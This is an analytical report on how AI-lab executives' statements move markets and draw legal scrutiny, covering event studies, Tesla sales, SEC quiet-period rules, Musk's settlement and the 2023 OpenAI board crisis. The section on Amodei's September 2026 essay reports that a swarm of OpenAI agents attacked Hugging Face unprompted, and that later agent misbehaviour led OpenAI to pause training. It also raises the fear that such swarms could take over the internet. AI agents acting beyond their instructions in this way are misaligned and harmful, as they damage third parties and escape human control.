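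Investors' reactions are the easiest to measure, because a listed company's share price can change within minutes of the news. Customers react more slowly, and the evidence is in sales figures or app downloads. Few figures exist for staff and officials, so evidence of their reactions tends to come from resignations, court documents and anonymous sources, as it did with Amodei's March memo. Officials occasionally act on a statement alone, as when the American securities regulator sued Musk over a post about Tesla and he settled.

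### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the chief executive. An event study estimates the effect of a piece of news by subtracting the movement expected from the market as a whole. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

Researchers base the prediction on how the share moved with the market over some months before the news. The usual formula for the predicted return is α + β × the market's return that day. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share responds to the market, so a share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and is usually close to zero.

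Amodei and Altman both called for slower AI development over the weekend of 12–13 September 2026. On Monday 14 September, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, closed down 10.72% in Tokyo, while the Nikkei 225 fell 0.81%, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】全球AI核心決策層認同AI需放緩，日韓科技股齊暴跌* (2026). If SoftBank had an alpha of zero and a beta of 2, its predicted return would be −1.62%, and its abnormal return would be −10.72 − (−1.62), or −9.10 percentage points. A researcher would next compare this with SoftBank's abnormal returns on ordinary days to see whether it is unusually large.

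The calculation doesn't identify the cause. Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026, which delayed SoftBank's chance to easily sell some of its stake. Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%* also mentions worries about SoftBank's borrowing, including a planned ¥1 trillion bond sale. Coincidences like these tend to average out over hundreds of events, but they can easily mislead somebody studying a single weekend.

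Until 2026 nobody could measure even roughly how a single statement affected the value of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, because a private company has no daily share price. Investors agree on a valuation when the company raises money, often months after the last round, and by then they have seen new models, new revenue figures and a different market. Researchers can't separate the effect of one memo from those changes. They could look at listed backers such as SoftBank instead, but those companies own many other things. Meta and Alphabet were already listed, though most of their income came from advertising.

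Listing doesn't solve the problem at once. On 23 November, Anthropic's third day of trading, its shares fell 1.4% while a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index rose 7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Drops Further Despite Tech Rally*. Subtracting the fund's return from Anthropic's gives an abnormal return of −8.4 percentage points, but two earlier days of trading are too few to estimate the shares' beta, their usual sensitivity to the market. Technology shares were rising because Jensen Huang had returned to Nvidia, and one analyst thought Huang would promote freely downloadable models that compete with Claude. That is the obvious explanation for the gap, and it has nothing to do with Amodei's words. The next day Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

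### What happened at other companies

*Corporate Sociopolitical Activism and Firm Value* (Bhagwat, Warren and colleagues, 2020) examined how investors reacted when companies took sides on divisive issues. It covered 293 such actions by 149 companies in 39 industries, according to TCU Magazine's *High-stakes Stances*. "Investors, on average, don't seem to like it," Bhagwat told the magazine. According to the paper, this is because investors see the company putting resources into something risky and uncertain instead of into making money.

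Investors' reactions varied a good deal around the average. Joshua Beck, one of the co-authors, told the University of Oregon that when a stand suited a company's customers and one other important group, the share price was unaffected and cash flow rose. Investors also minded less when the company explained how its stand was good for business, or when several companies took the stand together. According to a summary from the TCU Neeley School of Business, investors gave more attention to announcements by the chief executive than to those by a public relations team, and actions had more impact than statements.

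By that standard, Amodei took a fairly safe stand when he refused the Pentagon's terms in February. Many customers and employees agreed with him, and he gave a practical reason, that Claude was too unreliable to run lethal weapons. But the Pentagon was also a customer, and it could punish Anthropic in ways that ordinary customers can't.

Academic work on CEO activism may not apply well to AI labs. *CEO Activism and Firm Value*, by Mkrtchyan, Sandvik and Zhu, defines activism as taking public stances on social and political issues that are often unrelated to the company's main business. Investors learn little about a coffee chain's business from its CEO's views on gun control, but when Amodei says that AI is becoming too dangerous to develop at the present speed, they learn something about his company's main product and how soon the next version may arrive.

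Toffel and Chatterji (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism*, used experiments to avoid the problem of separating the effects of words from those of decisions. In 2015 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had opposed an Indiana law on religious freedom because he thought it would allow discrimination against gay people. In one experiment, people read this concern attributed to Cook, to a politician or to nobody in particular, to test whether it changed their views of the law. The researchers found that Cook could sway opinion.

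The other experiment asked 2,176 people how likely they were to buy Apple products. Some first read about Cook's opposition to the law, some read about his business philosophy, and the rest read nothing. Those who read about his opposition were the most willing to buy, particularly if they supported same-sex marriage. Apple's products and prices were the same for everyone, so the difference must have come from what people read. But participants only said what they intended to buy, minutes after reading about Cook, and some may have forgotten his position on the law by the time they needed a phone.

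Customers' reactions may also depend on whether other people can see what they buy. *Values and visibility* (2026), an experiment with 1,198 consumers on a chief executive's support for gun rights, starts from the idea that buyers may want to signal something to their peers as well as act on their own beliefs. A car is much more visible to other people than a chatbot on a phone, so drivers may be quicker than chatbot users to punish an executive for his politics.

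### What Musk's politics cost Tesla

*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by four Yale economists, gives the largest estimate of the damage an executive has done to sales. It uses monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in every American county from March 2020 to April 2025. The paper divides this period at October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter and his politics became much more prominent.

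Tesla had other troubles by then, such as ageing models and new competitors. These should have put off buyers everywhere, whereas Musk's politics should have put off Democrats in particular. So the economists used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how sales changed in counties with more Democratic voters and in counties with fewer. The method works only if the gap between the two kinds of county would have stayed the same without Musk's politics. That condition failed here, because buyers in the more Democratic counties had been growing steadily keener on Teslas before October 2022.

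The economists therefore tried two other approaches. In the first, they assumed that Tesla's earlier sales trend would have continued and measured how far sales fell below it. In the second, they also compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars, to cancel out any general enthusiasm for cleaner cars in Democratic counties. The two approaches gave similar results. Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million American sales up to April 2025, and would otherwise have sold 67% to 83% more cars. Rival makers' sales of electric and hybrid cars were 17% to 22% higher as a result.

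Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reported that industry analysts were sceptical. It noted that Tesla's American sales peaked at around 671,000 in 2023, whereas the estimate implies that Tesla would have sold roughly a million cars a year without Musk's politics. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built the extra cars. Another difficulty is that comparing counties shows only how much more Democrats turned away from Tesla than Republicans did, so calculating a national total also requires an assumption about how Republicans reacted.

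The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the size of the loss is much less certain than the fact that there was one. Musk offended Democrats, the people most likely to buy his cars, and polls support the idea that they turned against him. The share of Democrats who viewed him negatively rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025, while most Republicans came to like him.

However, Gillingham and colleagues' estimate combines the effects of Musk's words and actions. Over those years he also dismissed much of Twitter's staff, relaxed its rules on extremist posts, gave about $300 million to Republican candidates and led the Trump administration's cost-cutting department. The Tesla figure therefore greatly overstates the harm an angry memo can do to a company.

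### How statements from the labs compare

| Words | Channel | Observed effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman warns that Google is catching up, late 2025 | Memos to staff, which leaked | Unflattering headlines, but no visible loss of investors |
| Amodei refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Signed public statement | New users for Claude, and the loss of government work |
| Altman announces and then defends OpenAI's Pentagon deal, February and March 2026 | Posts on X, including a memo to staff | A surge in people deleting ChatGPT |
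| Zuckerberg says agents have advanced more slowly than he expected, July 2026 | Remark to staff, which became public | None that is easy to separate from other news about Meta |
| Amodei calls for slower AI development, September 2026 | Public essay | Support from rivals, a fall in chip shares and a refusal from the president |

Altman announced the Pentagon deal on X late on 27 February, hours after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. He said the agreement respected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those Anthropic had wanted. Many users didn't believe him, or disliked the deal anyway. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that Americans deleted ChatGPT 295% more often on 28 February than on the day before. That increase was from a low base, since few people delete a popular app on a normal day, and it doesn't measure how many users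 later came back.

On 2 March Altman published on X a memo he had sent to staff. He wrote that OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out surveillance of Americans more explicitly, and conceded that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Altman knew that outsiders would read his memo, unlike Amodei, whose own memo leaked two days later.

Most of the people who deleted ChatGPT were probably objecting to the deal itself. Altman's apology suggests that a few days' delay and a clearer contract might have kept some of them, but he changed the contract and the explanation at the same time, so it's impossible to tell which helped. Not all of Anthropic's new users that weekend came because of what Amodei had said. Some admired his refusal, and others were angry with OpenAI.

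Amodei's refusal is still the best example of a statement that helped a lab. Plenty of executives say they have principles, but he was easier to believe because he was giving up a large contract and had been threatened with worse. If he had published the same statement and then signed, it would probably have done Anthropic more harm than saying nothing.

In November 2025 The Information reported that Altman had warned staff in a memo of "temporary economic headwinds" from Google's progress and said he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". In a second memo in early December, he declared a "code red", told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. Both memos leaked, and the phrase "code red" was soon widely repeated.

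The leaks revealed that OpenAI's chief executive was worried, but Google had just released a strong new model, Gemini 3, and anyone could compare it with ChatGPT. OpenAI released a new model of its own within two weeks of the second memo. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion, up from $500 billion in a share sale the previous October. It might have raised more without the leaks, but the memos clearly hadn't driven investors away. The second memo was an order as well as an opinion, so if it helped improve ChatGPT, it did so because staff stopped doing other things.

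In July 2026, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Investors could have taken this as bad news, because Meta might earn money from agents later than expected, or as good news, because it might spend less on data centres in the meantime. Meta is listed, so an event study could in principle measure how its share price reacted. The study would have to start when investors learned of the remark, which may not be the day he made it, and end before Meta published its quarterly results, normally at the end of July.

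### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. His reasons were that AI was starting to help build its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, if equally out of control, could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

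The plan from Anthropic's CEO had three steps, but the company committed to only the first, which was to let independent evaluators work inside it with desks, badges and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their conclusions, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, which would need an exemption from American competition law. After that, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that letting outsiders watch is not the same as slowing down, and that any real slowing depended on somebody else.

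Rivals responded quickly. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not say what he would do about it. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman agreed with the general idea, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither he nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman did, however, promise to match Anthropic on evaluators. OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people after the Hugging Face attack, but Altman copied Amodei's proposal within days and might not have offered anything so specific without it.

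Investors could first react on Monday. For each American share or index, the table shows its return minus the S&P 500's return of −0.48%. This assumes an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.

| | Change on 14 September | Difference from the S&P 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PHLX index of chipmakers | −5.9% | −5.4 points |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.9 points |
| SpaceX | −2.0% | −1.5 points |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −1.7% | −1.2 points |
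| Communication services companies in the S&P 500 | +2.8% | +3.3 points |

The figures come from *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (The Standard, 2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) and *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026). Amodei can't have caused all of the market moves, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that Wednesday, and an attack on a Saudi pipeline had pushed up the price of oil.

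But oil and interest rates alone don't easily explain why Nvidia fell while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, suggested that investors were separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. A slowdown would hurt chip sellers and save their biggest customers money. The software makers ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday also gained between 4% and 7.4%, having fallen earlier on fears that AI companies would undercut them. For at least a day, investors seem to have believed that the slowdown might happen.

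Musk's endorsement did no obvious harm to SpaceX. Its shares did 1.5 percentage points worse than the S&P 500 but only about 0.3 points worse than technology companies as a group, and much of its business is rockets and satellites.

SoftBank's lenders also appear to have been calmer than its shareholders. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SoftBank had secured an $11.87 billion loan to invest in OpenAI after seeking $10 billion. But the lenders may have agreed to this before the weekend.

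Anthropic had no listed shares in September, so other companies' shareholders bore the immediate losses. Serious damage to Anthropic's own prospects should have become visible as it prepared to go public, but prospective buyers valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October, three weeks after the essay, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November. The buyers had already read the essay before they made these cuts, so revenue forecasts and the falling market explain the cuts better.

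Suppliers also forgave him. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron each lost between 3% and 6% of their value on the Monday after the essay. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that all four still joined a private sale of Anthropic shares in November, which raised $26 billion.

Some readers thought the essay was marketing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. A limit on every lab would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but didn't want AI companies to regulate themselves either way. Amodei's warning could well have been both sincere and good for business, and the share prices don't show which mattered more to him.

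Governments were much less receptive than rivals. On the Sunday, Trump played down the need for his administration to restrain AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026). He was worried about losing America's lead over China, and said that winning the race would help deal with the risks. China's state-run Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold the country back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto quotes it. Amodei's third step needed both governments to cooperate, and neither had shown any interest.

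Trump moved slightly towards the first step on 29 September, when he signed the voluntary accord on outside auditors. Amodei had made outside scrutiny a prominent demand, and his rivals' support had made it harder to dismiss as one company's scheme. But OpenAI had already paused training because its agents had misbehaved again, and that may have persuaded the White House more than anything Amodei wrote.

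## What the law lets a chief executive say

When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Anthropic had already told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, that it planned to sell shares to the public. That put the company in its quiet period, the time around a share offering when securities law limits what a company and its executives may say publicly. Other rules, which matter more once the shares trade, are meant to protect investors and don't require a chief executive to be polite.

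| Rule | What it forbids | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet-period rules (Securities Act of 1933) | Promoting shares to the public before registering the sale, or afterwards in writing outside the official prospectus | The SEC can delay the sale or sue, and buyers have a year to demand their money back |
| Rule 10b-5 | Misleading investors about something important, knowingly or recklessly | Damages, SEC fines, bans from running listed companies, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful fraud |
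| Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") | Giving important news to selected investors or analysts before the public | SEC fines, but investors can't sue under it |

Rule 10b-5 also covers sales of private shares, so it already applied to every lab, but it becomes much more dangerous to a company once its shares are listed. Courts presume that investors in a widely traded share rely on its market price, and therefore on any public falsehood that has affected that price. So one misleading post can lead to a lawsuit on behalf of thousands of people who never read it. The investors still have to prove that the statement was material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important, and that it caused their losses.

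Regulation FD applies only to companies that file public reports. If an executive deliberately gives material news to a fund manager, the company must publish it at the same time. If he does so by accident, the company must publish it within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later. The rule mainly covers disclosures to market professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade, so an executive doesn't break it by writing to his staff, even if the message leaks to a newspaper. But employees who learn material news from such a message can't lawfully trade on it until it is public.

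### A leaked memo in Groupon's quiet period

Groupon, which sells discount vouchers online, filed to go public in June 2011. Critics attacked its accounts, especially a measure of profit that left out much of the cost of finding new customers. Its chief executive, Andrew Mason, couldn't easily answer them in public. On 25 August he sent his staff a long memo that defended the company's marketing spending, dismissed its competitors and was very optimistic about its prospects. The technology site AllThingsD published it that day.

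Mason's memo gave prospective buyers the good news without the warnings in the prospectus. If a court had treated the memo as an illegal offer, buyers might have been able to return their shares for a refund. Groupon had already had to disown a prediction by its chairman, Eric Lefkofsky, that the company would be "wildly profitable".

In September newspapers reported that the SEC had questioned Groupon about the memo and that the company had postponed its presentations to investors. The memo was only one possible reason for the delay. Stock markets were also falling, and that month Groupon cut its reported revenue for 2010 by more than half because it had been counting money that belonged to merchants. Groupon went public on 4 November and raised $700 million. The SEC never publicly charged Mason or the company over the memo.

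Google faced a similar problem in 2004, when Playboy published an interview with the company's founders shortly before the listing. Google printed the interview in its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court found a violation. Talking too much in the quiet period usually causes delay and embarrassment, and the delay can be expensive if the market falls in the meantime.

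### What Amodei published before Anthropic's listing

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The notice gave no price or number of shares and said it was not an offer to sell, because SEC rules allow only a bare announcement at that stage. The SEC doesn't count a confidential draft as a formal filing, so until Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, it was in the strictest part of the quiet period, when a company may not offer its shares to the general public.

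Amodei kept publishing. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that he wrote a blog post in late July denying that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify. He published his essay on slowing down on 12 September.

Amodei could also speak privately to large investors, because a 2019 rule lets companies sound out institutions before a public filing. Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues reported in *Growth-slowdown dynamics* that he and his finance chief, Krishna Rao, were meeting potential buyers around the time of the essay. In some meetings the company stressed AI's promise for biology and medicine. Several investors thought Anthropic could keep growing even if it slowed some of its development. Rule 10b-5 applies to what executives say in such meetings, but ordinary investors don't hear it.

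The essay probably complied with the quiet-period rules. The SEC protects statements that a company makes more than 30 days before its formal filing, provided that they don't mention the offering and that the company takes reasonable steps to stop them spreading during the last 30 days. Amodei published the essay 44 days before the filing, but the second condition is harder to meet because newspapers around the world had already quoted it. Even without this protection, somebody would have to show that the essay promoted Anthropic's shares. Some readers thought it was marketing, but Amodei argued in it that the company's main product is improving too fast, which would be an unusual sales pitch.

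The SEC has made no known public comment on the essay. Its staff wait at least 20 business days after an offering takes effect to release their correspondence with the company, so any questions they asked Anthropic would not become public before mid-December. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) based the case for stopping the listing on Anthropic's finances and spending commitments, not on the essay.

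Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its executives' views could cost them money. The filing warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, from the Greek news site Newsbeast, reports that the filing says executives' statements have already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators, and that the consequences could include investigations, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect staff. The filing also warns that the company could face a backlash for failing to take a position, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

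Groupon had needed to distance itself from its chairman's words, but Anthropic did not try to do the same. Axios, as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), reported that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. The warnings in its IPO filing give Anthropic some protection if Amodei annoys another official, since shareholders could hardly claim that they weren't warned.

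The prospectus also had to be consistent with the essay. Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Amodei believed that AI agents might soon take over the internet, a prospectus that omitted this risk would have been hard to defend. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the prospectus's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

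The prospectus and the essay are still in obvious tension. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. In the essay, Amodei gave AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down. An investor could believe both, since a technology can be commercially essential and dangerous. Securities law requires Anthropic to describe the plan and the danger honestly, but not to resolve the conflict between them.

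### Netflix and the billion hours

In July 2012 Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in June. He had over 200,000 followers, but Netflix did not announce the figure in a press release or regulatory filing. Its shares rose from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day. That December the SEC's staff told Netflix and Hastings that it might recommend charges against them under Regulation FD.

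Hastings argued that a post to so many people was public, and that the news wasn't material anyway because he had already said that viewing was close to a billion hours. The SEC closed the inquiry in April 2013 without charging anyone. It said in a report that companies may announce material news on social media if they have first told investors which accounts to watch. An executive's personal page would not normally be enough without that notice.

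The report settled the matter for companies generally. A chief executive can announce quarterly revenue on X, for example, as long as the company has named his account as one of its disclosure channels. Hastings, who has direct experience of the rule, is now Amodei's colleague as Anthropic's lead independent director. But the Netflix inquiry concerned where Hastings published a true figure, so it provides little guidance on an essay about the dangers of AI or a message that was never meant to be public.

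### Musk, Tesla and the lawyer who was supposed to read his posts

On 7 August 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter: "Am considering taking Tesla private at $420. Funding secured." The shares closed nearly 11% higher. Musk had discussed the idea with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and said he believed it would provide the money, but the SEC found that he hadn't agreed a price or other key terms with anyone. In September it sued him for fraud and asked a court to ban him from running any listed company. Tesla's shares fell about 14% the next day, partly because investors feared losing him.

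Musk settled two days after the SEC sued, without admitting or denying the allegations. He and Tesla each paid $20 million. He remained chief executive but gave up the chairmanship for at least three years. Tesla had to add two independent directors and set up a committee of independent directors to oversee controls on his communications. Musk also had to get approval before publishing any written statement that could reasonably contain material information about Tesla.

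In December Musk told 60 Minutes that nobody had censored his posts since the settlement. The following February he wrote, without approval, that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars in 2019. About four hours later he corrected himself, saying he meant that production would reach a yearly rate of about 500,000 by the end of 2019 and that deliveries for the year would be about 400,000. The SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt and said he had not sought approval for any post about Tesla since the company adopted its policy.

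Musk's lawyers replied that the policy let him judge which posts were material. The judge told the two sides to negotiate, and in April 2019 they agreed on a list of subjects on which his posts would always need a securities lawyer's approval. The list included Tesla's finances, production figures, possible mergers and new lines of business.

In May 2020 Musk wrote that Tesla's share price was too high in his opinion, and the shares fell by about 10% that day. According to letters the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, the SEC thought he should have sought approval for the post, but Tesla considered it a personal opinion. In November 2021 he asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, and the SEC demanded documents about whether anyone had approved the question.

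Musk asked the court to end the arrangement in 2022, arguing that the government had pressured him into giving up his freedom of speech. The judge refused. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2023, noting that Musk had chosen to settle, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024.

Pre-approval worked badly because it depended on Musk submitting his posts and on directors being willing to confront him when he didn't. The SEC's main remedy was to go back to court, which is slow and awkward when the dispute is over one sentence. The settlement covers only his communications about Tesla, not those about SpaceX or xAI. Still, Musk's own lawyers may have talked him out of some posts, and the list of subjects told him what to ask about.

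Private investors have had mixed results suing Musk. In February 2023 a San Francisco jury cleared him of liability to Tesla's shareholders over the 2018 posts, even though the judge had told jurors to treat "funding secured" as false and reckless. In March 2026 another San Francisco jury found that two of his posts in May 2022 had misled Twitter's investors. After agreeing to buy the company, he had written that the deal was "temporarily on hold" because of doubts about fake accounts, and later that it couldn't go ahead until Twitter proved its figures. Twitter's shares fell, and investors who sold said they lost money as a result.

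The jury rejected the claim that Musk had run a wider scheme to push down Twitter's share price. The investors' lawyers estimated damages at up to about $2.6 billion, and Musk's side said it would appeal. Musk wasn't Twitter's chief executive when he wrote those posts, but Rule 10b-5 applies to anybody who misleads investors. A lab's leader can therefore also be liable for misleading statements about a company he wants to buy.

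### How a private diary became evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including emails, text messages and personal notes. Communications with a lawyer about legal advice are usually exempt, but marking a message confidential doesn't make it exempt. Once people have reason to expect a lawsuit, they must keep relevant documents, and a court can punish them for destroying any. Documents that a party uses in court normally become public unless the judge seals them.

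Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose by building a for-profit company. He also asked the court to remove both men from their posts. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private diary from 2017, when the founders were arguing over whether to remain a nonprofit. In one entry Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he worried about telling Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, writing that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B Corp is a for-profit business that commits to social aims.

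OpenAI said that Musk had taken the entries out of context, and that he himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control. Diaries also include ideas that their authors later reject. But Brockman wrote his when the decisions were being made and didn't expect Musk to read it, so a jury may find it more convincing than testimony prepared with lawyers nine years later. Brockman also disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion. Other exhibits and testimony dealt with Altman's dismissal in 2023.

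Musk lost on 18 May 2026, when the advisory jury found, after less than two hours of deliberation, that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once, and Musk said he would appeal. The case made Brockman's diary public, but the jury didn't decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise.

The same kind of disclosure helped Anthropic's case in its dispute with the Pentagon, when the lawsuit made public Michael's email saying that the two sides were very close to a deal. Even if a chief executive uses secure software and trusts all his colleagues, a lawsuit against the company over something else can still make his words public.

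### Brockman tells staff to think like a public company

On 3 December 2026, nearly seven months after the verdict, Brockman wrote a memo to OpenAI's staff about going public, and journalists at Bloomberg and CNBC had seen it by the next day. He told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would now be the company's "north star", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. This measure counts money that arrives soon as worth more than the same amount later. Weekly users had been a more important measure, but Brockman wrote that a company still has to turn users into revenue. He asked teams to plan around six months instead of two years, while keeping some long-term bets such as drug development.

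Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* adds that if the same spending would bring more users in one region but more expected revenue in another, Brockman wanted staff to choose the revenue. OpenAI would keep its free service but sometimes build new features for paying customers first. He told staff to accept the pressures that go with business discipline and to resist any that "get in the way of the mission", but he doesn't seem to have explained how to tell them apart.

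OpenAI had confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June, so Brockman was writing in the same strict stage of the quiet period as Amodei in September. His memo mentioned the planned listing, so it probably doesn't qualify for the protection given to statements made more than 30 days before a public filing. But it was much less promotional than Mason's memo at Groupon. It also came out alongside a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target.

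OpenAI's reply to that report may have been riskier than the memo. Constantin writes that the company said its enterprise revenue rate had doubled in the third quarter and its advertising business was growing fast. SEC rules let a company preparing to list keep publishing the kind of factual business information it regularly gives customers, but encouraging figures released in response to a story that worried investors are closer to promotion. The SEC has not publicly objected.

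### What the law leaves alone

The law allows an executive to give opinions that turn out to be wrong. Amodei's estimate of the odds that AI destroys humanity could mislead investors if he didn't believe it, or if he left out facts that undermined his basis for it. Someone who merely thinks the figure is absurd has no claim. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague promises, such as his pledge on listing day not to bend to business pressure, because reasonable investors don't treat such promises as precise commitments.

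The First Amendment protects political speech from the government even more strongly, though the courts disagree about whether the Pentagon violated that protection in Anthropic's case. The amendment doesn't stop a company's board from objecting to what its chief executive says, but California law bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. A board there would therefore be wise to object to a statement's harm to the company rather than to the statement's politics.

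Frank criticism inside a company is mostly lawful too. Altman could in theory have sued Amodei for defamation over the March memo, which accused him of lying, but a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew a factual claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Calling OpenAI's employees gullible isn't defamation because it is an insult rather than a factual claim.

If Anthropic had been listed in March, a securities lawyer reading the draft would have worried most about the Pentagon's late offer on bulk data. The offer was news about negotiations that could affect a large part of the business, and sharing it with more than 2,000 employees could have stopped all of them from trading Anthropic's shares until it became public. The lawyer might well have removed that passage and left in the insults, which only Amodei or Anthropic's board could have insisted on taking out.

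## What happened when boards removed a founder

When warnings fail, a board can quickly dismiss a founder, but he may return. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back. Nvidia's directors accepted Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026 and said they did not intend to reinstate him, but reinstated him less than a week later. Neither man had enough votes to overrule his board. Nvidia is a chip supplier to the frontier labs, not a lab itself, but its directors met some of the same resistance.

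### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman (who chaired it) and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for the company. The outsiders were Toner, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever sided with the outsiders, and on Friday 17 November the four dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman from the board.

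On paper, the four directors were very secure. Their nonprofit controlled the for-profit company and had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion but had no board seat, and it heard about the decision only minutes before the public did.

The directors said publicly that Altman's lack of candour had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. Toner gave some on a podcast in May 2024, six months after Altman had returned as chief executive. She said he had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures.

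Brockman resigned within hours of the dismissal. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive but soon tried to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Late on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

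On Monday the staff published a letter calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The signatories said they would leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here* counted 505 signatories that day, including Sutskever, who wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and its chief technology officer soon promised to match their pay.

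Many of them also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, up from under $30 billion earlier that year. If the company collapsed, the shares might be worth nothing. An employee could admire Altman, fear for the company and want to sell, so we can't tell from the letter how much of its support was for him. Some employees told Business Insider the following month that they had felt pressured to sign and hadn't wanted to work for Microsoft.

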